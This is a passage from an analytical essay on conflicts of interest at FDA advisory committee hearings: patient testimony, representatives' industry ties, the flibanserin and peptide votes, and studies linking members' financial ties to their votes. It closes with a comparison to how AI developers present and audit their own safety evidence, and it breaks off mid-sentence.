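Forty-three percent of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and those who did were 11% more likely to support approval. Rand told the Harvard Gazette (*Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?*, 2025) that 44% of patients and relatives disclosed one, mostly for travel. The researchers did not look for undisclosed ties, and the 11% figure covers everyone who disclosed a conflict, whether for travel or consulting.

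Earlier research seems to show a much stronger link. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and reported odds ratios of 3.0 to 6.1 for favourable testimony from speakers with financial conflicts. An odds ratio here is the odds of support among speakers with a conflict divided by the odds among the rest, so 1 would mean no difference. Part of the gap arises because odds ratios and percentage differences are different measures. If 78% of speakers without a conflict favoured a drug, a figure 11% higher would be about 87%, and the odds ratio would be roughly 2, which is still below the earlier range but closer to it than the 11% figure suggests.

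The 99% is more worrying than the 11%. Even a good drug fails some patients and gives others side effects, and hardly any of those patients turned up. Rand does not know why. One likely reason is that patients who stopped taking a drug have little motive to spend a day at a hearing about it, and the sponsor has no motive to pay for the trip. Suppose that 1,000 people take a drug in a trial and only 50 feel much better, some of whom would have improved on a placebo. Testimony from ten of those 50 is enough to fill an hour. Even if all of it were true, the committee would get a badly wrong idea of how often the drug works.

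Cancer-drug meetings show the same pattern. *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* (2016) describes an analysis of 103 cancer patients who spoke at meetings between 2009 and 2014. More than 90% supported the drug, and about 30% reported ties to its maker. Only six speakers gave negative opinions, and none of them reported a tie.

Patients do not always side with the company, though. White, Leiter and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory scripting*, studied 19 meetings at which device panels discussed the safety of implants such as surgical mesh and metal hips. Patients, patient advocates and physicians had the least speaking time and were the most likely to call for the strictest measures, such as recalls. White and colleagues counted company-sponsored patients as industry speakers, which makes the remaining patients look more critical. But the main reason these patients were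 more critical is probably that the products were already on sale. Thousands of people had used them, and those with injuries had a strong reason to attend. Before approval, almost the only people with experience of a drug are those who took it in the sponsor's trials.

FDA guidance keeps committee members from asking a speaker about money, but they can still ask the sponsor how many trial participants it approached to speak and how it chose them. A meeting organiser with a budget could also pay the travel costs of a few participants picked at random, including some who dropped out. The sponsor would have to forward the invitations, since only the trial staff know who the participants are.

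### Representatives on the committee

A public speaker's possible bias matters less than a committee member's, because a member can vote. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2013 to 2022. They searched online for each representative's roles in patient groups and medical research charities, and checked those organisations' annual reports and websites for donations from drug companies in the year of the meeting. They counted a representative as active in an organisation if the representative led it or worked with it repeatedly, even without pay.

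| Share of meetings with a representative active in a group that received money from | Patient representative | Consumer representative | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug company | 25.8% | 17.4% | 38.0% |
| The sponsor under review | about 7% | about 5% | 10.7% |

The 10.7% amounts to about 25 meetings in ten years. Representatives often did not mention these affiliations at the meeting. They may not have told the FDA either, because the disclosure form does little to prompt them. The relevant section, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and has no explicit question about organisations.

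An earlier study found a tie between industry and a patient group in only 9% of representatives' appearances between 2009 and 2012. Kanter and Mankowitz's 38% is higher partly because it counts meetings, most of which have two representatives, and a meeting counts if either has a tie. Per appearance, their figure works out at roughly 22%, still more than double the earlier one. Kanter and Mankowitz suggest that they found more ties because they included more kinds of organisations and roles and searched more widely.

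Their count is probably too low, because they assumed that a group had no drug industry donors when they could not identify its donors, and they did not count companies that make only devices. But the percentages don't measure how much money was involved. The founder of a small group that depends on company donations counts the same as a board member of a large charity that received one modest grant. According to research that Kanter and Mankowitz cite, 68% of patient advocacy organisations take industry money, but only 12% get more than half their income from it.

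The figures for single committees need even more caution. At the nervous-system committee, 88.9% of meetings had a consumer representative with such a tie. But only 39 people filled the consumer seat across 224 meetings, so one long-serving member could account for most of a committee's total. The data also end in 2022.

The study did not test whether representatives with ties vote differently. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman, 2026) quotes Kanter as saying only that it is "reasonable to question" whether the ties affect votes. An older report by the finance professor Joseph Golec and a colleague found that patient representatives voted for approval more often than other members, but *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* quotes Golec as saying that the sample was small. Patients might also vote that way without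 any funding, because they want more treatments.

Part of the problem with consumer representatives is recruitment. Public interest groups have complained to the FDA that many of these seats are empty or go to people with ties to industry, universities or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*. Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to rewrite the form and publish its authorizations. The form should be easy to change, but publishing the authorizations may require new ethics regulations, if the officials who spoke to GAO are right.

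### Flibanserin: two votes and a campaign

Flibanserin is a daily pill for women with distressingly low sexual desire, a diagnosis called hypoactive sexual desire disorder. In 2010 a committee voted unanimously against it, citing serious safety concerns and a lack of clear benefit, according to The BMJ (2015). The drug's maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, sold it to a small company, Sprout Pharmaceuticals. The FDA rejected it again in 2013 without a new committee vote.

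Sprout then helped to create and fund Even the Score, an advocacy group that accused the FDA of neglecting women's sexual health while approving several drugs for men, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes. In January 2014, ten leaders of women's groups met the head of the FDA's drug centre to discuss this inequality, according to ISSWSH (2016), a professional society for women's sexual health that defended the approval. Members of Congress also wrote letters. Opponents were furious, and one of them, Tiefer, told The BMJ that the campaign was "hijacking feminist language of choice and fairness".

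In June 2015 two committees met jointly to consider flibanserin. They heard almost two hours of testimony, mostly from supporters, some of whom Sprout had flown in, according to The Week's *FDA panel backs 'female Viagra' approval, controversially*. "I want to want my husband, it is that simple," Amanda Parrish, a mother of four, told them (Medical Xpress, 2015). The committees voted 18–6 in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that August.

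It is tempting to conclude that the campaign bought the vote, but much else had changed:

| | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | One committee of 11 | 24 members of two committees, one of them for drug safety |
| Evidence of benefit | Trials missed their target for desire, which women recorded in a daily diary | Another trial met its target, using a questionnaire about the previous four weeks |
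| Evidence on safety | Concerns about fainting and low blood pressure | New studies of driving the next day and of drinking alcohol |
| Publicity | Boehringer's campaign about the disorder | Even the Score |

Boehringer's campaign did not win a single vote in 2010, so publicity on its own was not enough.

The wording of the options also helped Sprout. Members could support approval with warnings on the label alone, support it only with further safety measures, or oppose it. All 18 yes votes were for the conditional option, and the result would have been reversed if seven of those members had voted no. The Hospitalist's *FDA advisors urge physician certification for flibanserin* suggested that the vote might have gone the other way without the possibility of requiring doctors to be certified.

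The new evidence was not very strong. Mad in America's *Members of FDA Advisory Committee Offer Perspectives on Flibanserin Approval in JAMA* summarises a later article on the case by three of the 2015 members, Walid Gellad, Kathryn Flynn and Caleb Alexander (who later sat on the aducanumab committee). Women on the drug had about 0.5 more satisfying sexual events per month than women on placebo. Only two of the 25 volunteers in the alcohol study were women, though the drug was meant for women. The FDA had raised doubts about the questionnaire in its briefing document, but the meeting did not focus on the switch from diary to questionnaire.

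Oakes reports in *FDA sheds light on flibanserin approval* that FDA officials explained the decision by citing convincing evidence of a modest benefit, the absence of any other drug for the condition, and reassuring data on real-world use. But when the FDA rejected the drug in 2013, it already had the successful trial, and there was no other drug for the condition then either. Between the rejection and the approval, the sponsor added safety data and the campaign grew. The safety data could justify the reversal, but pressure from the campaign might also have made the FDA more willing to accept them, and nobody outside the agency can tell how much each mattered.

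*Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism (2022)* uses the case to argue that companies can co-opt programmes meant to bring citizens into scientific decisions. The risk seems real, even if the campaign's effect on the vote is unclear. The testimony also had a more basic flaw. Gellad and colleagues noticed that many of the women asking for the drug had been through the menopause or had had cancer, and so might not have qualified for it. This added to committee members' worries that doctors would prescribe it too widely.

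### What patients know that trials do not measure

None of this means that Amanda Parrish was insincere. Sponsors look for people who already like their drug, and most patients cannot afford to fly to Maryland on a weekday. A paid ticket is therefore weak evidence that the money changed what anyone said. If the FDA banned sponsored travel and put nothing in its place, it would mainly hear from people who are rich, live nearby or belong to a well-funded organisation.

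Patients can also tell a committee things that are missing from the briefing documents. A trial measures the outcomes its designers chose, and may not record which symptom makes it impossible to work or how much risk people would accept to be rid of it. People who have lived with the disease are well placed to help members weigh a typical treatment harm against a typical disease event. Matthew McCoy, a medical ethicist, told Medscape that public comment could in principle improve deliberation for this reason, though speakers' ties to sponsors concerned him (*Are FDA Panel Votes on Psych Drugs Tainted by Public Speakers' COIs?*, 2020).

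Patients are much less reliable on whether the drug caused their improvement, since they cannot know how they would have done without it. Ellis Unger, an FDA official who opposed the approval of eteplirsen, made about the right distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* quotes him as saying that the agency should listen to patients about "what matters to them" but should not approve drugs on anecdotes that the data do not support. A chair could make this distinction explicit by asking speakers to describe their condition and what they would want from a treatment. Members have no regulatory or ethical guidance on what role testimony should play in their votes, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Ethics and Effects of Individual Patient Testimonies in Public Health Decision Making*, which describes the grant behind Rand's research.

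### Does testimony move votes?

Rand's study was not designed to test whether public speakers influence committee votes, and the only direct figures come from 3D Communications, a firm that sells hearing preparation to sponsors. Its paper *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* covers 193 meetings on new drugs and devices from 2007 to 2014 at which members of the public spoke. Committees voted for approval 79% of the time when most speakers favoured the product and 50% of the time when most opposed it, an odds ratio of 3.7.

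The article, written by a firm that coaches sponsors, opens with a much higher odds ratio of 11.3. That figure comes from its most favorable subgroup, the four busiest committees, which held 44% of the meetings.

Even the 3.7 may not reflect any influence, because product quality confounds this comparison, as it does the one for framing. A drug's results affect both who speaks and how members vote, since excellent results attract grateful patients and doubtful ones attract critics. 3D Communications acknowledges that it did not account for all the factors that could affect a meeting's outcome. It also reports that 77% of members surveyed in 2012, and 81% in 2015, said that public comments could influence their vote in some way. That influence could be slight, and people are often poor judges of what sways them.

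Rand's team has been interviewing committee members and former FDA staff about how they use testimony, which should at least show how members think they use it. An experiment like the one proposed for framing would be more convincing. One group of specialists would read only the briefing documents, a second would also watch a recording of real testimony, and a third would do both knowing who had paid for the speakers' travel.

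## Committee members' financial conflicts and how they vote

Committee members who vote must report a sponsor's money to the FDA, although public speakers don't have to disclose it. Federal law treats most members as part-time government employees and bars them from matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The FDA has granted many exceptions over the years, so researchers can compare how members with and without industry ties vote.

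### How the FDA screens members

Before each meeting, FDA staff identify the companies and products that the outcome could affect. Each member then completes a confidential form listing investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and other relationships related to the topic. According to GAO's 2026 report, staff look for direct financial conflicts and the looser ties that FDA calls appearance issues.

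| | Financial conflict | Appearance issue |
|---|---|---|
| Typical example | The member owns shares in the sponsor or a competitor | The member has a close relationship with someone at the sponsor |
| What lets the member take part | A waiver | An authorization |
| Legal test | The need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict, or the interest is too small to matter | The government's interest in having the member outweighs a reasonable person's doubts |
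| What the public learns | The type and size of the interest and the reason for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting | Nothing |

The FDA's 2016 draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation*, gives examples of appearance issues, which can include ties more than a year old. A member who gets neither a waiver nor an authorization cannot attend the meeting.

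Committee members with a potential conflict of interest stay away from meetings more often than they receive a waiver to attend. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA sent 2,566 invitations to members of the 17 drug committees that do not specialise in opioids. According to GAO, members stayed away because of a potential conflict in 123 of these cases and received a waiver in 51. The cancer committee had 57 of the absences and 24 of the waivers, probably because so many cancer specialists work with drug companies.

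The financial interests that the FDA waives can be fairly modest. In January 2025 it granted a waiver to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, for a meeting on an injection for leg pain. Its reasons were that the committee needed the member's expertise and that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments, not counting property.

It is hard to know how consistently the FDA applies these tests. The agency used to publish a step-by-step procedure, which included a $50,000 limit on the combined interests of a member, spouse and minor children, but withdrew it in 2019 to update it. A 2012 law requires the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews members' interests, but in March 2026 the replacement was still an unpublished draft.

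### What the screening misses

The disclosure form depends on members' honesty and memory. FDA officials told GAO that they do not check members' answers against other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. This seems too dismissive, because the federal Open Payments database lists what companies pay physicians. Khan and colleagues, who studied the stomach and bowel committee, suggest using it to find ties that members did not declare.

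The limited period the form covers is a bigger gap. It covers current interests, as well as jobs, contracts and grants under negotiation. For speaking, writing and expert witness work, it goes back only 12 months. A member who votes in June and signs a consulting contract with the sponsor in September would have had to report it on the form only if the two were already negotiating in June.

The prospect of paid work from the sponsor after the vote can influence members even if nobody has promised it. Rewards are also hard to distinguish from ordinary contracts, since companies hire leading specialists anyway. An organiser could ask members to accept no money from the sponsor for a year after the vote, or at least to report it. Open Payments can be used to check whether physicians kept their word, but it does not cover most statisticians.

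Some influences aren't financial. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", which arises when members are already too convinced of a position. A researcher who has spent 20 years defending a theory may have more at stake in a vote than someone with $5,000 of shares. Kanter and Mankowitz showed that the form also captures little of the work that patient and consumer representatives do for industry-funded groups.

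### The painkiller vote

The most striking figures on conflicts and votes come from a single meeting in 2005, when a committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, the class of painkillers that includes celecoxib. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

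*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) gives these numbers, citing newspaper and journal reports. According to one headline it cites, ten voters had industry ties. If so, the 93% is probably 28 of their 30 votes, and each person's three votes were hardly independent. The consultants may also have been the doctors who prescribed these drugs most and saw them help people. The gap is large enough to justify suspicion, but votes from one meeting are not enough to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the experience that attracted it.

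### The first systematic count

Lurie, then at Public Citizen, and his colleagues examined the transcripts of 221 drug meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant declared a financial tie. Members stayed away because of a conflict only 1% of the time.

The voting analysis used one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about particular products. Relative risk here means the chance that a member with a financial tie votes for the drug, divided by the chance that a member without one does. For ties to a competitor, the relative risk was 1.20, so those members were 20% more likely to vote yes. For ties to the sponsor, it was 0.74, which suggests those members were less likely to vote yes. But only 11 meetings were usable for that estimate, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so sponsor ties could have had a sizeable effect in either direction.

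Oddly, people who worked for a competitor favoured the sponsor's drug. Lurie and colleagues suggested that this may be because the FDA screens out the worst sponsor conflicts more strictly, or because any tie to industry may indicate a friendly attitude towards it.

Lurie and his colleagues also recalculated each result without the members who had financial ties, and no outcome changed from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took the study as proof that the agency's policies were working. Lurie replied that nobody would accept this amount of conflict in a jury just because the verdict stayed the same.

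This test also can't show a reversed outcome when it removes only one biased member's vote. Taking one yes vote out of a 7–5 result leaves a 6–5 majority, even if an unbiased replacement would have voted no and produced a tie. The test also ignores anything that member said to persuade the others.

Lurie's team found evidence of the opposite, but it is no more reliable. Removing members with financial ties made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. However, many of these votes were unanimously in favour, and removing any member from a unanimous yes vote reduces its margin.

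### The study the FDA paid for

The FDA accepted Lurie's calculations but not his interpretation. It argued that a member who has ties to a competitor and votes for the sponsor's drug is voting against their own financial interest, so the study reflected well on members.

The agency then commissioned a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, by Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009). They analysed 172 votes, adding later meetings, up to early 2008, and including vaccines, other biological products and devices. They found "no evidence" that a financial conflict makes members more likely to vote in favour of that interest.

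Ackerley and colleagues found much the same pattern as Lurie. Members with sponsor ties were somewhat less likely to support the product, and members with competitor ties somewhat more likely, but neither relative risk was statistically significant. In a separate simulation, the researchers estimated that members with competitor ties would have cast about 83 yes votes if they had voted like their colleagues. They actually cast 95, a statistically significant difference.

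Excluding members with financial ties changed 7 of 139 outcomes. Six of the changes created or broke a tied vote. The seventh was a reversal. In May 2007, a committee voted 9–6 that the benefits of the nasal-spray vaccine FluMist exceeded its risks for certain young children. For that result to reverse, at least four of the nine yes voters must have declared financial ties.

The study is weak evidence about devices. Ackerley and colleagues left out 69 of the 101 device meetings in their sample because the panels had voted on approval "with conditions", which was harder to interpret as a yes or a no.

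The FDA's argument is reasonable if the concern is that members vote to make money. But a member who votes for a competitor's drug may still be biased, because a consultant to one company may hope for work from several, and may get used to seeing a disease the way companies do.

### Ties to the sponsor alone

The largest study is by Pham-Kanter (2014), who later studied patient and consumer representatives under the name Kanter. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings from 1997 to 2011, and separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds ratios below are for members with each kind of tie, compared with members who had none.

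| Member's tie | Odds ratio for a vote favouring the sponsor | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.77 to 1.75 |
| Advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 |

(The intervals are estimates from the published odds ratios and p-values.)

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties are associated with a bias towards the sponsor and that mixed ties are not. This is plausible, since someone who works for several companies has less reason to favour one. But the intervals for 1.49 and 1.16 overlap heavily, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The results are therefore stronger evidence that exclusive ties matter than that mixed ties are harmless.

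The advisory-board result is the most worrying, because even the low end of its confidence interval is above the estimate for exclusive ties in general. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, also voted more favourably. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors voted less favourably than members without ties.

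When a researcher tests this many kinds of tie, one or two may look important by chance, although a p-value of 0.005 is not easy to dismiss. A company may also choose advisers who already believe in its product, in which case the money did not create the bias, but the committee would still have a biased member.

### What these odds ratios do to a vote

Suppose a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting yes, or odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises the odds to about 2.24, which is a probability of 2.24 ÷ 3.24, or 69%. An odds ratio of 4.97 raises the odds to about 7.46 and the probability to 88%.

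The extra yes votes matter only when they are decisive. On a committee of twelve where a 6–6 tie counts as a failure, one member decides the outcome only if the other eleven split six to five in favour. If each of them independently has a 60% chance of voting yes, the probability of that split is

*462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵ = 22%*

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six people from eleven. The tie therefore changes the result in 22% of the 9% of cases in which it changes the member's vote, or about 1 meeting in 50. For a member of the sponsor's advisory board, the same calculation gives 22% of 28%, or about 1 meeting in 16.

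The effect grows with the number of members who have ties:

| Members with ties, out of twelve | Chance of a majority yes, odds ratio 1.49 | Chance of a majority yes, odds ratio 4.97 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| One | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Three | 72.4% | 83.8% |

Many committee votes are not close. In Lurie's 2006 study, 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous. If each member of a twelve-person committee had a 90% chance of voting yes, the other eleven would split six to five only about once in 400 meetings, so one member's conflict would hardly ever matter. This calculation treats the votes as independent, which they are not, because real members see the same evidence. A conflict matters most at hearings like the one on Medtronic's blood-pressure device, where a single vote could decide the outcome. An organiser who expects a close vote therefore has more reason to be strict about conflicts.

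### Later studies

Khan and colleagues examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of the stomach and bowel committee from 1998 to 2018. Members with a financial tie to the sponsor had slightly higher odds of voting yes (odds ratio 1.18), but the difference was not statistically significant. From 2006 on, no member had a tie to a sponsor, and the share of votes by members with any tie fell from about a third to roughly a tenth or less.

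A 2017 study by Jing Xu and colleagues, including Lurie, who had moved to the FDA by then, used the agency's internal records to examine appearance issues. GAO reports that they found 201 appearance authorizations across 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014. They found no association with voting, but the study had little statistical power, as Lurie noted in his 2024 testimony for CSPI, the consumer group he now heads.

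In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, the economists Cooper and Golec (2019) found that the link between members' financial conflicts and their votes depended on how a conflict was defined. Under the FDA's narrow definition, conflicts had a weak but consistent link to votes for approval, but under a broader one, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported little significant evidence that members vote in their own financial interest. In both versions, members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their finances did.

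### Why the studies disagree

Four of the studies give estimates that can go side by side:

| Study | Measure | Tie to the sponsor | Tie to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Relative risk | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) |
| Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 | Relative risk | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Pham-Kanter, 1997–2011 | Odds ratio | 1.49 (about 1.04 to 2.14), sponsor only | Not in the published summary |
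| Khan and colleagues, 1998–2018 | Odds ratio | 1.18 (0.56 to 2.39) | 0.94 (0.47 to 1.91) |

The studies disagree less than they appear to. If members without ties vote yes 60% of the time, Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49 equals a relative risk of 1.15, which is no larger than Lurie's effect for competitor ties. Khan's interval includes 1.49, so that study doesn't contradict Pham-Kanter's.

Few voters have ties to the sponsor, which is the main difficulty in measuring whether those ties affect votes. Khan and colleagues had only 33 votes from members with such ties. Their sample of 34 meetings was too small to show even that committees were more likely to recommend a drug whose main trial had succeeded (odds ratio 3.94, interval 0.55 to 28), so it can't rule out a modest effect of financial ties.

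Screening also removes the most informative cases, so none of these studies can show how people with large conflicts would vote if the FDA stopped screening them. Members with the largest conflicts usually stay away, either by choice or because the FDA tells them to, and most of the remaining ties are small. In Ackerley's data, 83% of the consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less. In the CSPI testimony, Lurie compared judging the system by the conflicts that remain to judging a sieve by what slipped through. The comparison is fair to the FDA, which gets little credit for the conflicts it keeps out.

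Members who receive waivers are not typical, because the FDA grants waivers partly to get expertise it needs. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper, therefore tries to separate the effects of skill and bias. Votes also differed by profession in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, where the odds of voting against approval were nearly 2.5 times as high for members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians as for physicians. If physicians also do more consulting for companies, some of that difference will look like an effect of consulting in a comparison that ignores profession.

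Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as a financial tie. Ackerley and colleagues treated a small fee the same as a large one, and a grant to a member's employer the same as income to the member. Mixing serious conflicts with trivial ones would dilute any real effect. Cooper and Golec's results show that the definition can even change the direction of the effect.

Gentilini and colleagues accurately call the evidence on members' ties and votes mixed, but this may suggest that the evidence is equally weak for every kind of tie. Pham-Kanter's study deserves the most weight because it is the largest of the four in the table and the only one to isolate exclusive ties. An exclusive tie to the sponsor probably goes with a small bias in the sponsor's favour, and a seat on the sponsor's advisory board with a larger one. The evidence that members with ties to competitors also favour the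 sponsor's product is weaker, and financial self-interest would not explain such a bias.

### Exclusion and lost expertise

If conflicts have only a small effect, excluding people who have them could do more harm than good. FDA staff and former committee members told GAO in 2008 that the experts the agency wanted were the same ones companies sought for their research. For example, the committee that reviewed the diabetes drug muraglitazar in 2005 had to consider whether the drug harmed the heart, but it met without a cardiologist, partly because its only one had a conflict.

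Cooper and Golec found that after a 2007 law limited the number of waivers, members' average expertise fell sharply and, unexpectedly, votes for approval increased. If members with ties had been pushing committees towards approval, removing them should have reduced those votes. However, the FDA also replaced voting in turn with simultaneous voting in 2007, and the mix of drugs that came before committees may have changed, so the rise in approval votes is harder to attribute to the law than the fall in expertise is. Congress removed the limit in 2012.

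Poor recruitment may also partly explain the shortage of independent experts. The FDA relied heavily on word of mouth, which limited the number of candidates, and GAO thought that wider outreach might help. In Lurie's data, members with financial ties accounted for 20% or less of appearances on 7 of the 16 drug committees, but 51% on the committee with the highest share. Some fields have closer links with industry than others, but a gap that wide suggests that the FDA could have found more independent experts for some committees.

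An organiser can draw on an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a vote. The FDA has sometimes issued limited waivers, which let a member join the discussion but not vote. It can also invite a specialist as a guest speaker who declares any financial ties and answers questions. This would have solved the muraglitazar problem. A respected specialist may still influence ten votes by speaking, so the chair should announce the specialist's ties at the start of the day and again just before the specialist speaks.

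The strictest rule should apply to people who advise the sponsor and none of its competitors. In the research, their votes favor the sponsor most, and if they were excluded, the committee could still hear from them because the sponsor can call them as its own experts. The evidence does not justify excluding someone with small ties to several companies if that would leave the committee without anyone who understands the disease.

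### The peptide panel

All of this assumes the FDA is trying to limit conflicts, but in July 2026 critics accused it of choosing a committee because of its members' conflicts.

The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee advises the FDA on which substances certain pharmacies may use in made-to-order medicines. On July 23 and 24 it considered seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of better sleep, more energy and other benefits. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted to make them easier to get.

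The FDA's new panel on peptides was mainly made up of health professionals who prescribe, produce or promote them, according to Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. Earlier panels on the subject had consisted of academics and researchers. Al-Faruque reported that FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest the week before the meeting.

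An FDA committee narrowly backed several peptides even though the agency's scientists warned that nobody had shown them to be safe or effective (Associated Press, *FDA panel narrowly backs unapproved peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr*, 2026). On the first day, the committee voted against the staff's advice on two, BPC-157 and KPV (Semuels, *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, 2026). ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026) put the final number backed at six, although Fidler's report put it at four.

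Most of the voting research depends on the distinction between sponsor and competitor, which has little meaning here because this was not a hearing on a sponsor's application. Someone who sells peptides benefits if the whole market grows, whichever company makes them.

Meetings on general questions had weaker safeguards even before this one. In Lurie's 2006 study, members had financial ties in 34% of their appearances at such meetings, compared with 23% at meetings on particular products. The public record gave no details for 60% of the conflicts declared at general meetings, compared with 14% at product meetings. The FDA also classified the 2005 painkiller meeting as general, so studies of product votes alone leave out the two most disputed cases.

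People who prescribe peptides know things that academics may not, such as how patients use them and what side effects they report. The FDA could have learned this by inviting prescribers to testify. But it gave them votes, and the margins were narrow enough that a committee like the earlier ones might well have reached the opposite result.

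## When an AI developer presents its own safety evidence

Critics of the peptide panel could compare its votes with the written advice of the FDA's own scientists. People who judge an AI developer's safety evidence rarely get a second opinion of that kind. The developer runs most of the tests, writes the report and usually decides whether the results are good enough for the model to be released.

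### Who receives the case, and in what form

| Form | Main reader | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| System card: a published report on a model's tests and risks | Anyone | Criticise it, usually once the model is out |
| Safety case: a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The company's managers and board | Stop training or release |
| Model report under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office | Ask for more evidence and, under the AI Act, restrict the model |
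| Access before release | The US government | Run its own tests |
| Outside audit | Not settled | Not settled |

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its internal process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. Under this process, a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by staff, and another to move from there to public release. The company publishes system cards for its most advanced models and brings in outside testers for the most capable ones.

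Safety cases for AI are less developed than the name suggests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For now, the company wants developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good outputs.

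Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, management can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This resembles an advisory committee that sits inside the sponsor. It does sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions. In September 2026 the company announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that its new model was the first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. (The announcement also told customers how capable the model was, so it was not purely a confession.)

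Governments receive more safety evidence from AI developers than they used to. Developers that follow the EU code send the AI Office a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that covers these reports and the company's duties under a California transparency law. The framework applies mainly to released models, and only in some cases to models the company uses internally.

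A June 2026 U.S. executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued in October that the result was licensing in practice. The process has no public hearing, so outsiders cannot see what evidence the government asked for or how it judged that evidence.

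The newest arrangement is the outside audit. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to deadlines. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must have both an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models by December 31, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

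### The same steps as a drug hearing

| Step | Drug or device | AI model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the tests? | The sponsor, often after advice from the FDA | The developer, with some additions by outsiders |
| Who fixes the endpoint in advance? | The sponsor, in a protocol it files with the FDA | The developer, in a framework it can rewrite |
| Who holds the raw data? | The sponsor, but the FDA gets each patient's records | The developer, which decides what outsiders see |
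| Who writes the opposing document? | FDA reviewers | Nobody, as a rule |
| Who words the question? | The FDA | The developer |
| Who pays the reviewers? | The FDA, partly from fees that companies must pay | The developer, a charity or the reviewers themselves |
| Who publishes dissent? | The FDA, before and after the meeting | Whoever has a contract that allows it |

AI compares better in the endpoint row than it might have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. Readers can hold a company to that commitment. But a developer that changes its framework has to explain the change only to the public, not to a regulator such as the FDA, as a sponsor must when it changes its primary endpoint halfway through a trial.

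The closest thing to an FDA reviewer is an "embedded" assessor, an outsider who works inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four such groups in November 2026. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they show how much the developer still controls:

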